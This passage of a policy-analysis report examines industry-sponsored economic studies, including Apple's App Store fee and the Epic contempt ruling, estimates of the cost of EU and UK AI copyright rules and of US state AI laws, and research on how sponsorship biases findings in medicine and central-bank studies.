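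Apple's staff had also done their own economic analysis, which did shape the decision. In May 2023 they compared two plans. One had no commission but tight limits on the look and placement of links, and the other had a 27% commission and few limits. They also estimated "breakage", the share of customers who give up when a link takes them out of the app, and looked for the point at which a developer would earn more by staying with Apple's payment system. Apple eventually combined the 27% commission from the second plan with the tight limits from the first.

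The tipping point is easy to derive. A developer that sells through Apple at the full rate keeps 70% of the price. One that uses a link keeps 1 − *f* − *k*, where *f* is Apple's fee and *k* the cost of processing the payment, but loses a share *b* of its customers. If the price is the same in both places, the link pays only when

(1 − *f* − *k*) × (1 − *b*) > 0.70.

With *k* at the 3% that Apple allowed for, the results are as follows.

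| Apple's fee on linked purchases | Where the fee comes from | Share of customers a developer can lose before the link stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The plan without a commission | 28% |
| 12% | Low ends of Analysis Group's ranges, added | 18% |
| 27% | The fee Apple charged | 0% |
| 44% | High ends of the ranges, added | The link loses money even if every customer stays |

Apple knew that processing a payment would cost developers more than 3%, so with a 27% fee they would lose money by using links even if every customer who followed one completed the purchase. The judge found no evidence that any developer had chosen to use links and pay the fee. Analysis Group's ranges include both a fee that would have made links worthwhile and one that would have made them pointless, so Apple could not have used the study to determine which fees would comply with the order. The breakage estimates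 addressed that question directly, and Apple did not volunteer them.

### A fee that has to be set again

The judge held Apple in contempt, barred it from charging any fee on linked purchases, and referred the company and one of its officers for criminal investigation. On 11 December 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the contempt finding. It saw no clear error in the judge's findings about the Analysis Group report, and added that the contempt finding rested on other grounds anyway. But it reversed the ban on fees, reasoning that a permanent ban was a punishment Apple could not end by complying, and that the original order ruled out only a fee high enough to prevent linked purchases.

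The appeals court then suggested how to set a lawful fee. Apple should recover only the costs that are "genuinely and reasonably necessary" for handling external links. These would include some payment for intellectual property that linked purchases directly use, reduced because most of that property already serves purchases inside apps. Apple should get nothing for the security and privacy features it provides for external links, and it should not charge a fee until the judge approves one.

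Analysis Group estimated what Apple's services are worth to developers, while the court asked what links cost Apple. A link that brings a developer thousands of customers may cost Apple almost nothing, so the study would not settle the fee even if it had been done earlier. The court proposed hearing expert witnesses from both sides or appointing a technical committee like the one in Epic's case against Google. It also mentioned analysis by an independent, court-appointed firm. Apple objects that neither side had briefed or argued costs on appeal.

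Apple asked the Supreme Court in May 2026 to overturn the contempt finding, arguing that the 2021 order does not mention commissions and that a court cannot hold a company in contempt for violating an order's "spirit". The Supreme Court took the case on 30 June (Constantin, 2026, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*) and limited its review to one legal question (iClarified, 2026, *Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal of App Store Contempt Ruling*). Meanwhile, the trial judge refused to put the case on hold, and in August Apple won only a short stay (Law360, *Apple Gets Brief Pause In App Store Case From High Court*). The justices will hear argument in January 2027 (AppleInsider, 2026, *Supreme Court won't hear Apple & Epic's case until January 2027*). In November, 32 states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft backed Epic (Levytam, 2026, *32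 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*). Spotify and Microsoft both sell through the App Store and would gain from a low fee.

The justices are not reviewing whether Analysis Group's estimates are right. If Apple wins, the contempt finding on the fee will be overturned. Apple says the proceedings to set a new fee should then end too, although the judge could still change the wording of the order for the future. If Epic wins, the next fee will probably depend on expert evidence that the other side has had a chance to challenge.

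### Under oath and in a press release

An expert who testifies in an American federal court is subject to rules that do not apply to a study released to the press. The expert must hand over a written report that gives every opinion and the reasons for it, the facts and data considered, the fee, and a list of cases in which the expert has testified in the past four years. The other side's lawyers can question the expert before the trial and again in court, usually with help from their own economist. A judge can exclude testimony that rests on unreliable methods. Draft reports and most of what the expert and the client's lawyers write to each other generally do not have to be handed over.

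In the 2021 trial, Epic and Apple each paid for experts whose evidence the other side could challenge. Epic's accounting expert, Ned Barnes, calculated that the App Store had an operating margin of more than 75%. The judge accepted his calculation after hearing Apple's objections to the way he had allocated costs. The definition of the market often decides an antitrust case, and the judge accepted neither side's. Epic's economists had treated Apple's own store as a market, which made Apple a monopolist by definition. Apple's had included all video games, which made its share small. The judge settled on mobile game transactions.

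The court needed Apple's internal documents, as well as cross-examination, to establish how Apple had set its fee. The first contempt hearing, in May 2024, lasted six days and included seven witnesses. It left the judge suspecting that Apple had presented a "reverse-engineered, litigation-ready justification". The judge then ordered Apple to produce all its documents on the decision. Apple claimed that many were confidential legal advice, but later withdrew or lost most of those claims. The documents provided the proof at a second hearing in February 2025. A journalist or legislator's assistant who receives a company-funded study cannot demand such documents.

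Court filings also contain figures that nobody has tested in this way. To show how big the App Store is, Apple told the Supreme Court that it processes "hundreds of billions of dollars in mobile app transactions every year", citing its own press release of May 2025. The release announced an Apple-supported study by a Boston University economist and an economist at Analysis Group. The study estimated that the App Store "facilitated" $406 billion of billings and sales in the United States in 2024. That total includes advertising shown in apps, as well as groceries and taxi rides bought in apps, all paid for through other systems. Apple has said that developers pay it no commission on more than 90% of such sales, so the disputed commissions apply only to the remainder.

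Consultancies can reasonably defend their work. Economists who testify appear before the same courts and regulators for decades, and opposing lawyers search their earlier reports for contradictions, so bending a result for one client can ruin their reputation with the next. The same firms work for complainants as well as dominant companies, and often for competition authorities. They also do not control what a client does with their findings. Analysis Group could say that Apple asked it to value the services and that it had no say in when Apple chose a fee. The judge called Apple's reliance on the study a sham, but a study can be careful even if it played no part in the client's decision.

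The argument from reputation is convincing where an opponent will read the report closely and has the data to test it. It is much weaker for a study written for a press conference, because few people will try to reproduce it and any penalty for an exaggerated total is likely to come after the vote. The European Commission's guidance on economic evidence in competition cases reduces this problem for studies that companies submit to it, but does not cover those they give to newspapers or members of parliament.

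### The $300 billion bill

Some industry-funded studies are aimed at legislators, including one on the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. The bill, which Senators Amy Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley introduced in 2021, would have barred the largest platforms from favouring their own products over those of businesses that depend on them. A Senate committee approved it in January 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it. CCIA, the trade association behind the €115 billion cloud figure, represents several of the companies the bill would have covered. It commissioned NERA Economic Consulting, whose economists Christian Dippon and Matthew Hoelle estimated that the bill and related proposals would cost about $300 billion.

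*The Economic Costs of Structural Separation, Line of Business Restrictions, and Common Carrier Regulation of Online Platforms and Marketplaces*, a 2022 paper by Dippon and Hoelle, treats the proposed duties as equivalent to the three older kinds of regulation in its title: splitting up a company, barring it from certain businesses, and making it serve all customers on equal terms, as governments once did with railways. Dippon and Hoelle estimated what would be lost if platforms could no longer run their services as a single system. They also estimated how many firms would later grow past the size thresholds, and expected the rules to reach more than a dozen companies beyond the original few.

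The $300 billion total depends mainly on that equivalence. The Act did not order any company to break itself up, and a platform could defend a practice by showing that it protected safety or privacy, or that it was needed to maintain the platform's core functions. If, for illustration, such defences saved half of the integrated services that the estimate counts as lost, and cost is proportional to the services lost, the total would fall to $150 billion. CDI made a similar choice when it applied the AI Act's high-risk costs to all AI spending. In both cases the critic assumed the broadest reading of a rule whose scope was still in dispute, although a cautious company might well give up a lawful service rather than defend it in court.

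Opponents of the bill used the figure again in the 2026 debate. By then, platforms would bear part of the cost of adapting even without the bill. The Epic case requires Apple to allow payment links, and Google, which also lost to Epic, has had to loosen the rules of its Android app store. Legislators in 2026 could also look at how similar rules had worked in the EU, which had been applying its own since March 2024.

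### Europe's Digital Markets Act, after the fact

The Digital Markets Act sets duties for "gatekeepers", the large platforms that many businesses need to reach customers. Among other things, gatekeepers must let users choose their browser and let developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The Act required the Commission to review it by May 2026, and companies and campaigners published studies of its effects in the months before. A study done after the rules took effect has an advantage over NERA's because it can use observed prices and behaviour.

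Apple again commissioned Analysis Group, this time to study European developers' prices after they moved to new App Store terms that lowered Apple's commission by about ten percentage points. The study, published in November 2025, found that developers had kept prices the same or raised them for about nine in ten products. Most of the money saved, around €20 million, went to developers based outside the EU. Apple presented this as evidence that the Act had not delivered the lower prices its supporters had promised.

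The price finding is believable, since standard economics predicts it for many digital goods. A developer with cost *c* per sale that pays a commission *t* earns

[(1 − *t*) × *p* − *c*] × *q*(*p*),

where *p* is the price and *q*(*p*) the number of buyers at that price. If *c* is zero, as it nearly is for virtual coins in a game, the commission shrinks the profit at every price by the same proportion, so the best price does not change. If each sale costs the developer €1 and a 1% price rise loses 2% of buyers, the best price is 2 ÷ (1 − *t*). It falls from €2.86 to €2.50 when the commission drops from 30% to 20%. Services that pay a royalty for every subscriber should therefore cut their prices, while game makers may keep the saving.

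That makes the study a poor measure of the Act's benefits. Higher earnings could pay for new apps or keep small developers in business, and neither would show up in the prices of existing products within a few months. Apple had also chosen the new terms itself. In April 2025 the Commission fined the company €500 million because its restrictions still stopped developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers. The Act is most likely to lower prices by letting developers' websites compete directly with Apple's payment system, and the Commission's decision implies that this competition had barely begun. The study measures the effects of Apple's version of the rules, which may differ a good deal from those of full compliance.

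ECIPE and the policy group EPPP surveyed 3,500 consumers and reported results unfavorable to the Act. ECIPE gets its core funding from a Swedish free-enterprise foundation and also does paid work, such as the cloud study for CCIA. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of less than two percentage points, so chance is a smaller problem than attribution. People can report that a search takes more clicks or that they see more pop-ups, but they may not know which law or which company's choice is responsible. They also cannot report on an app that would never have launched without the Act.

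BEUC, the European consumer organisation, concluded the opposite in its own report, arguing that consumers had benefited. BEUC is also an interested party, since it campaigned for the Act. It receives membership fees from national consumer groups, foundation money and grants from the EU, whose institutions wrote the law. A survey picks up irritation at a new screen more easily than the benefits of competition. BEUC's argument has the reverse weakness, because a list of new rights leaves out the irritation. A new choice of browser or app store is a real change, but its existence does not show how many people use it or whether they are better off.

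In February 2026 the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels research centre, judged the existing studies a poor basis for assessing the Act. CERRE's members, which include large platforms, telecom operators and national regulators, pay for its work. Favouring either side would have pleased some members and annoyed others, so its judgement is harder to attribute to self-interest than Apple's or BEUC's.

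A better study would compare Europe with countries where the same companies kept their old rules, much as Ford tried to assess telecom investment by comparing it with investment in other industries. Britain and Switzerland are plausible choices for the first two years, but companies sometimes change their products everywhere at once, which would make the comparison understate the Act's effect. The study would need detailed records of prices, downloads and abandoned purchases, most of which belong to the gatekeepers. The Commission can demand information from gatekeepers, but its compliance workshops have relied heavily on what the companies chose to present, and some participants did not disclose their links to those companies.

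## What are the figures in the AI policy fights built on?

Most estimates of what an AI rule would cost are calculated by multiplying two numbers, AI's contribution to the economy in some future year and the share of that contribution the rule would remove. Nobody can observe either number when the study is published. The first is usually so large that even a small share of it comes to billions. If AI adds £500 billion a year, a rule that removes 5% of the gain costs £25 billion. No court has forced the consultancies to disclose their files, as a judge forced Apple to do, so readers have to rely on the published method notes.

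### Britain's £220 billion

AI companies train models on huge collections of text and images, much of it under copyright. British law has a copyright exception for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of such collections, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed extending the exception to companies, while letting copyright owners opt out.

Microsoft then commissioned a study from Public First, the consultancy that produced the first of Google's €1.2 trillion estimates. Public First surveyed about 1,000 businesses and modelled four possible rules. If companies could mine anything they can lawfully access, with no opt-out, AI would contribute £510 billion to British GDP in 2035. If they needed a licence for every copyrighted work, it would contribute £290 billion. An opt-out with legal force and transparency duties, similar to the EU's rules,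 would cost £60 billion compared with the freest rule.

Like Public First's model for Google, this one adds up the gains from using AI on individual tasks. According to the method note, Public First used a language model to identify which tasks depend on things that copyright rules might restrict, such as fine-tuning (training an existing model further on specialised data). This is a sensible way to sort thousands of tasks, and academic economists do it too, although the answers can change with the wording of the question.

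The next step is harder to defend. In the freest scenario, Public First assumed that AI "reaches its full potential". In the others it reduced the gain through effects it called "minor" or "moderate", but it did not publish their values, so outsiders cannot recalculate the £290 billion or test how it would change under milder assumptions. Modest reductions become large when a model multiplies them. If a licensing rule made access to new models, fine-tuning and everyday use each 17% less valuable (an illustrative figure), the gain would fall to 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83, or 57% of its full value, which is about the ratio of £290 billion to £510 billion.

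Public First did not model a scenario in which the law stays as it is. Commercial mining in Britain usually needs a licence already, so the strictest scenario resembles current law on paper. But Public First also assumed that new models would reach Britain later than the EU, and that some firms would avoid uploading documents to ordinary AI assistants for fear of breaking the law. Neither assumption fits recent experience well. The share of British businesses using AI rose from 16% to 25% during 2025, according to the Office for National Statistics. The £220 billion figure is the gap between an ideal outcome and a bad one, not what Britain would lose by keeping its current law.

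A reader can find two other problems in the report without the model. It gives the loss as 43% of AI's potential in one place and 25% in another, without explaining the difference. A 25% loss would be about £130 billion. It also claims that 19% of businesses use specialised TDM tools, "equivalent to over 1 million" firms. That is 19% of the roughly 5.5 million businesses Britain had in 2024, but about 4.1 million of those had no employees, and Public First surveyed only people in firms with at least one other employee. The same share of the remaining 1.4 million firms is about 270,000. Even that is probably too high, because the sample had roughly equal numbers of micro, small, medium and large firms. Large firms are rare, but they use the tools far more often than small ones (35% against 13%).

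Public First had made a similar forecast for Microsoft in 2024, putting AI's potential contribution in 2035 at £550 billion. Microsoft's announcement, *AI could boost UK GDP by £550 billion by 2035, research shows*, listed three bottlenecks (infrastructure, commercial awareness and skills) and did not mention copyright. The forecast two years later was slightly lower and depended on Britain adopting the freest copyright rule in the world.

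Public First's 2024 report, *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, estimated that if AI took five years longer to roll out fully, its effect in 2035 would be more than £150 billion smaller. In the 2026 model, a licensing rule does almost one and a half times that much damage. Public First could reply that licensing would make AI less capable as well as slower to arrive, but the size of that effect depends on the values it did not publish.

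### The publishers' reply

Three publishers' organisations hired the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum to review the Microsoft study, a paper by the think tank Centre for British Progress, and the Europe Economics study of AI investment, CCIA's *Estimating the impact of a TDM exception* (2025). According to the News Media Association's *Big Tech ‘Fantasy Economics’ Fails*, the reviewers found that none of the three showed a net gain for Britain, and that the studies treated copyright as the main constraint on AI, left out the creative industries and ignored the growing market for licences. CCIA replied the same day in *Oliver & Ohlbaum’s attack on UK AI sector research* (2026), calling the review a "hit job".

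The reviewers are right about the net effect. Public First acknowledged that owners' licensing income would probably rise as the rules became stricter, but left that income out and asserted that it was unlikely to make up the loss. CCIA objected that the reviewers were applying the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public policy, to studies that never claimed to be full appraisals. That is a fair defence of a study that estimates only one effect, but Public First also concluded that a commercial exception was "in the best interests of the whole of the UK economy", which only a net estimate could support.

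Licensing income alone could not close a gap of £220 billion, because worldwide revenue from selling AI training data is about £2.2 billion a year. Leaving that income out would matter only if the true cost of a licensing rule were a small fraction of Public First's figure. That is quite possible, so the undisclosed "minor" and "moderate" values are a more serious weakness than the missing licensing income.

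The reviewers are mostly right about how Public First treats the other constraints. A scenario in which AI reaches its full potential has, by definition, no shortage of skills, electricity or computing power, so copyright is the only remaining constraint. Microsoft's own vice president for external and legal affairs, Hugh Milward, said in 2024 that "planning, power, and permitting" were critical to faster investment. CCIA replied that its own study and Public First's started from existing activity, which already reflects energy costs and similar problems. This is a better defense of a study of current investment than of a forecast of GDP in 2035.

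The argument about licensing is more evenly balanced. Publishers point to deals between AI companies and content owners. CCIA notes that every deal the reviewers cited involved at least one American party, and that American developers rely on "fair use", which courts have applied to some unlicensed training. A licensing market can therefore grow where the law is permissive. But many of the deals cover private archives or paywalled material, which developers could not simply take under most copyright exceptions, so they are weak evidence of what would happen to payments for pages that anyone can read.

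The publishers also made questionable claims. They said the creative industries contribute £146 billion to the economy, but £62 billion of that comes from software and computer services, including AI companies. Without those, the figure is £84 billion. The head of the News Media Association warned of "catastrophic consequences" for the creative and media sectors, but the association reported no estimate of them. The review is good evidence that the technology companies had not proved their case, but it does not show that an exception would harm the economy.

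### What the government did with the evidence

A 2025 law required the government to assess the economic effects of four options: leaving copyright law unchanged, requiring licences in all cases, creating a broad exception, and creating an exception with an opt-out. The departments for science (DSIT) and culture (DCMS) published the resulting *Copyright and AI Impact Assessment* in 2026, but put no money values on the options and chose none of them. The government preferred the opt-out exception when it opened its consultation but no longer does, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

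DSIT and DCMS gave one total for AI's benefits, £55–140 billion of extra output in 2030, and called the estimates "highly uncertain". They calculated it from an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to British productivity growth. The total covers all the benefits of adopting AI, so a copyright rule could remove only part of it.

Public First's figures are for 2035. If the OECD's range applied in each of the ten years to 2035, output would end up 4–14% higher. That is £120–410 billion on an economy of about £3 trillion, and somewhat more if the economy grows in the meantime. Public First's £510 billion lies above this range, and its pessimistic figure of £290 billion lies well within it. Applying Public First's 43% loss to the OECD range would give a loss of about £50–180 billion. Faster progress in AI than the OECD expected would raise all these figures, including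 the loss.

The government's own figures need the same scrutiny. It projected that the British AI sector would be worth £20–90 billion in 2030 by assuming growth of 10–40% a year, based loosely on earlier technologies from railways to mobile phones. The range is wide because the method is little more than an analogy. Government departments also noted that sales of training data equal about 1% of worldwide investment in AI, and inferred that data is not the main cost of building a model. But developers have taken much of their data without paying, so the 1% is a poor guide to what they would pay if they had to license everything, as the departments partly acknowledged.

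DSIT and DCMS had better evidence on what holds businesses back. About 1% of firms told the Office for National Statistics that legal risks related to copyright had stopped or delayed their use of AI. In Public First's survey, 39% of firms that use text and data mining cited legal risks of any kind. Both figures can be correct, because the first covers copyright risks across all firms and the second covers all legal risks in a small group. Neither measures the main danger in Public First's model, that developers would keep their best AI models out of Britain.

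The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to disclose information about their training data, and some companies warned that such duties would drive models away. DSIT and DCMS reported that withdrawals in response to these rules had "not been seen in the EU". Elsewhere they mentioned that Meta had held back a new Llama model from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. The two statements are compatible, because Meta made that decision before the duties applied. The European record is reassuring about duties like the EU's, but it is less useful for predicting the effects of requiring every model sold in Britain to have licensed all its training data, which no large economy has tried.

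The assessment discloses most of its interested sources, though unevenly. It names Microsoft as Public First's client and CCIA as the sponsor of the Europe Economics study, and warns that CCIA's members largely favour an exception. It cites a 2024 Frontier Economics paper on the damage from losing access to base models without naming a funder, so readers cannot tell whether the paper was commissioned. It also uses a survey on delayed product launches by ACT, which it describes as "a tech SME trade body", but Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple provided more than half of ACT's funding.

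The departments used Public First's survey but prudently left out its GDP totals. Public First found that 74% of TDM users considered external data essential and 59% considered internal data essential. In their assessment, the departments misreported the 59% as the share of firms for which external data matters more than internal data. The mistake is small, but it put a finding that the survey never produced into an official document. The government has since promised research that could put values on the options.

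### Europe's €600 billion

The EU allows companies to mine works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out. In 2026 the European Commission asked for evidence on whether to reopen the rule. On 3 June, CCIA warned in *Rewriting EU AI and Copyright Rules Puts €600 Billion at Risk* (2026) that restricting it could cost "up to €600 billion annually". CCIA called the study behind the figure "independent" and did not mention that its European arm and Google had commissioned it, although the study's title page does. The head of the Publishers Association had likewise called the Oliver & Ohlbaum review "independent" after helping to pay for it.

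The figure comes from *The TDM equation* (Thelle, Tranholm-Mikkelsen and Andersen, 2026), written at Implement Consulting Group with advice from an economist at Germany's Ifo Institute. They started from the firm's 2024 estimate, made for Google, that adopting generative AI would bring gains of €1.2 trillion a year. They then added €450 billion from the firm's 2025 study with Google, for faster research and European sales of AI. They estimated that restricting text and data mining (TDM) would remove 36% of the €1.65 trillion total.

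| Part of the €600 billion | Amount a year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Slower adoption | €175bn | Firms adopt AI one year later |
| Less powerful AI | €275bn | AI can no longer do the hardest reasoning tasks in the model |
| Lost research | €90bn | The delay and the weaker AI also slow research |
| Lost development | €60bn | European AI companies sell less |

Thelle and colleagues assume a one-year delay, which they call conservative, and measure the loss when the delay has its largest effect. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, so a one-year lag reduces it most in the middle, when it is growing fastest. They expect that point in the mid-2030s, when the lag would leave adoption about seven percentage points lower. Seven points is 14% of the 50% adoption they expect by then, and 14% of €1.2 trillion is roughly their €175 billion. The gap would shrink as late adopters caught up and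 disappear once everyone had adopted, so the €175 billion is a loss for a particular year, although "annually" makes it sound permanent.

The €275 billion figure for less powerful AI depends on a test by the Swiss research project Apertus. Researchers fine-tuned the same model twice, once on a standard collection of examples and once on that collection without the examples that had restrictive licences. On a multiple-choice exam that asks the model to reason step by step, the score fell from 0.51 to 0.25. CCIA reported this as a loss of "up to 50%" in AI capabilities. The exam offers four answers to each question, so a model that guessed would also score 0.25. A fall to chance suggests that the filtered model could not handle this exam format, and is weak evidence that it reasoned half as well in general. The filtering made almost no difference on simpler tasks.

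The filtering also differs from what a copyright reform would do. It removed ready-made training examples because of their licences, but developers can write or buy replacements. Mining the open web matters more at the earlier stage, when a model learns from trillions of words. For that stage, Thelle and colleagues cite a less alarming result, in which respecting existing opt-outs removed about 8% of English text and left a small model performing close to one trained without that restriction. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) also found that developers can currently train good models while obeying websites' instructions to crawlers, though it tested models of a size that a university can afford. These results support keeping the opt-out, as CCIA wants, but they do not measure how much worse models would be if developers had to ask permission for everything. Models would probably be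 worse, since those trained only on openly licensed text score noticeably lower.

To convert the exam result into an economic loss, Thelle and colleagues used O*NET, an American database that rates the difficulty of work activities. They usually assume that AI can automate tasks up to level 4, but for complex reasoning they lowered the limit to level 3. A score of 0.25 does not imply a drop of exactly one level, and a smaller drop would have produced a smaller loss. The estimate also depends on Europeans losing access to strong models trained elsewhere. A European bank could still use an American model unless the EU applied its copyright rules to models trained abroad, which is only one of the reforms the study considers.

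The smaller parts make it less clear what the total measures. Thelle and colleagues based the €200 billion from producing AI on forecasts of worldwide AI revenue and Europe's likely share. Revenue overstates the contribution to GDP, because part of it pays for foreign chips and software. To estimate how much of the €200 billion would be lost under restrictions, they used evidence that countries with broader copyright exceptions have more AI patents and start-ups. The United States is one of those countries, and it leads in AI for many reasons besides copyright. The British departments warned that a similar finding in CCIA's research "does not imply causation".

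The €600 billion, like the figure it builds on, is gross. In an annex, Thelle and colleagues estimate that generative AI would raise productivity growth by 0.8 percentage points a year, but only 0.35 after subtracting the contribution of the other information technology it would replace. If the same ratio applied to the €450 billion in the first two rows of the table, that amount would fall to about €200 billion, and the total to about €350 billion. The lower total would still depend on the one-year delay and the drop from level 4 to level 3.

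The total also combines several policies. Thelle and colleagues attribute €175 billion to regulatory uncertainty and €425 billion to mandatory licensing, transparency duties and new opt-out systems together, so the study doesn't show what a better opt-out standard alone would cost. It also leaves out copyright owners' gains. The European Parliament's *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025) sets up a more complete calculation, which includes the new works that royalties pay for and the cost of collecting those royalties.

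### State laws in America

In the United States, the main disputes concern state laws. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies that made or used such systems would have had to assess their effects and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The Common Sense Institute, a free-enterprise think tank in the state, estimated in 2025 that the law would leave Colorado with about 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030.

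Colorado has roughly three million jobs and an economy of about $550 billion, so both losses are about 1.3%. A regional economic model can calculate the multiplier effects of a shock, but somebody has to choose the size of the shock first. No company had yet operated under the Colorado law, so there were no records of compliance costs or stopped projects. The result therefore depends mainly on how much the institute assumed the law would hold businesses back. A 1.3% loss across the whole economy is a lot for a law aimed at particular decisions, although many employers and lenders make such decisions.

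The estimate cannot be checked against actual results because the original law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law due to start in January 2027. Whether the estimate influenced these decisions is unknown. Governor Jared Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it, and technology companies had lobbied against it from the start.

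Industry groups also want Congress to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. They argue that fifty different sets of rules would be ruinous. A figure often heard in this debate, $1 trillion over ten years, comes from a 2022 estimate about privacy laws by ITIF, the think tank behind the €31 billion claim about the AI Act. ITIF assumed that every state would pass its own privacy law, and counted what companies would spend complying with the laws of states other than their own. About twenty states have passed broad privacy laws since California began in 2018. Most of these laws are similar, so a company that complies with one has done much of the work of complying with the next.

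The figure is a poor guide to the cost of state AI laws, which cover different companies and impose different duties. The argument is sounder than the number, because conflicting definitions and deadlines do create work that protects nobody. An estimate for AI would have to count only the extra cost of differences between states, since a federal law would also impose duties, and subtract the benefits people lose when Congress cancels a state's protections without replacing them.

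Official estimates can also be too low. California officials estimated that compliance with one of the state's rules would take 120 hours. Language models estimated 400–580 hours for the same task, three to five times as much. At an illustrative $100 an hour, the difference is $28,000–46,000 for each company. The models' figures are also only estimates, which depend on the instructions and the kind of company assumed. They may include every conceivable task, where a real compliance officer would reuse last year's paperwork.

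But officials were also estimating, and an agency that wants to adopt a rule has a reason to expect an easy process. Timesheets kept by a few dozen companies during the first year of the California rule would be better evidence than either estimate.

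## Does the sponsor change the finding, and by how much?

When officials and companies disagree about the cost of a rule, one pair of estimates isn't enough to tell how much of the gap comes from their interests in the outcome. To measure a sponsor's effect, researchers need many studies of the same question, some with an interested sponsor and some without. Medicine has thousands of such studies and economics has a few dozen. Nobody appears to have assembled a set for technology policy.

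### Drug trials and passive smoking

In 2017 Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. For this review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues collected 75 papers that compared trials sponsored by drug and device makers with other trials. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

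If half of independent trials favour a product, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64% of sponsored trials do, not that sponsors inflate the benefit by 27%. Nineteen of the papers covered the size of the benefit, but they reported it too differently for the reviewers to combine the results. The reviewers had only four papers on side effects, and their interval (0.64 to 2.93) is too wide to show a difference in either direction. TranspariMED (2017), which campaigns for fuller reporting of trials, nevertheless told its readers that company trials routinely find less harm.

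Weaker methods do not explain the gap. The Cochrane reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other trials in how patients were assigned to groups, how many dropped out, or whether researchers left out planned outcomes. Sponsored trials were better at concealing who received which treatment, but their conclusions matched their results only 0.83 times as often as those of other trials.

A newer comparison, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone (279 of 303) and 80% of those they funded jointly with others (85 of 106). Both shares are probably higher than for trials in general, because successful trials attract more citations. Trials that companies funded alone were only 1.15 times as likely to favour the sponsor,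 but the same gap looks much larger as an odds ratio, which is 2.9.

*Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles. Of the 39 that called passive smoking harmless, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry. After controlling for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review, Barnes and Bero found that the odds of this conclusion were 88 times as high for authors with such ties. The ratio between the shares of reviews reaching it is smaller. If one in eight independent reviews did (an illustrative figure), about 93% of industry-linked reviews would, roughly seven times the share. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 16 to 477, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but even the low end is large.

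Review authors decide which studies to trust and how to weigh them, while a trial's protocol settles most choices in advance. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, which pooled medical meta-analyses from 1998 to 2023. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely overall to report statistically significant findings that suited the sponsor. The odds were 22.4 times as high among observational studies, in which researchers choose the data and adjustments, but the difference was much smaller among randomised trials. A ten-year forecast of a law's cost leaves its author at least as much choice as an observational study does.

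### Central banks judge their own policy

Economists have studied this much less. Barrios and colleagues knew of only two economics papers that measured the effect of conflicts of interest in published research. One, by Asatryan and colleagues, found that government-funded studies report larger fiscal multipliers, meaning more output per unit of public spending. The other is about quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds on a large scale to stimulate the economy.

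*Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of how quantitative easing affected output and prices in the United States, Britain and the euro area. On average, the studies found that buying bonds worth 1% of GDP raised output by 0.24% at the peak. Papers written entirely by central bankers reported an effect 0.152 percentage points larger than papers with no central-bank authors. Since about 60% of the 116 authors worked at central banks, this implies an effect of roughly 0.15% in purely academic papers and 0.30% in purely central-bank ones, or about twice as large. All the central-bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the academic ones did.

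Looking for reasons, Fabo and colleagues also found that authors who reported larger effects had better careers afterwards. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with a gain of about half a rank, where a full rank is, for example, the step from economist to senior economist. In their survey of 24 central banks, 38% always had managers review papers before release. The German Bundesbank is an exception in that its leaders opposed bond buying, and its researchers found smaller effects on output than academics did, though the evidence for that is statistically weak.

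Fabo and colleagues could not rule out a simpler explanation, that people who believe in the power of central banks go to work for them. They found no sign that authors judged their own bank's programme more favourably than others, which is some evidence against loyalty to an employer as the cause. Academics have their own bias because journals prefer strong results, but that would make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

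Weale and Wieladek challenged the result in 2022, showing that part of it loses statistical significance when extreme estimates count for less. Weale was not a neutral critic, since he had sat on the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates. In a sequel, *Fifty Shades of QE: Robust Evidence*, Fabo and colleagues replied that most of the extreme estimates came from influential central-bank papers in respectable journals, and said they saw no reason to give them less weight. In SUERF's *Fifty shades of QE* (2023), a short account of the dispute, they describe the gap as a longer tail of high estimates among central-bank papers. If so, a few papers account for much of the average gap, and the twofold difference can't be assumed to hold for any particular paper. The European Central Bank published the 2021 paper in its own series, so at least one central bank was willing to release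 an unwelcome finding.

### How much trust do readers withdraw?

Barrios and colleagues also measured how a conflict of interest affects readers' trust. They showed economists and a representative sample of Americans short descriptions of research findings, asked how much they believed each one, and then disclosed a randomly chosen conflict. Trust fell by 28% on average. The drop was about a third among the public, 29% among ordinary economists and 25% among leading ones, according to Chicago Booth.

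The type of conflict mattered more than the amount of money. Trust fell by 37% when an author had received a $10,000 consulting fee and by 44% when the fee was $1 million. It fell by 52% when a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the paper. When the company waived that right, trust rose by 12%. This matters for studies of platforms and cloud services, where the sponsor often holds the only data. Specialists were more lenient towards their own field. Economists who study industries and competition lost less trust in an antitrust paper by an expert witness than financial economists did, but more in a paper on trading strategies by a financial consultant.

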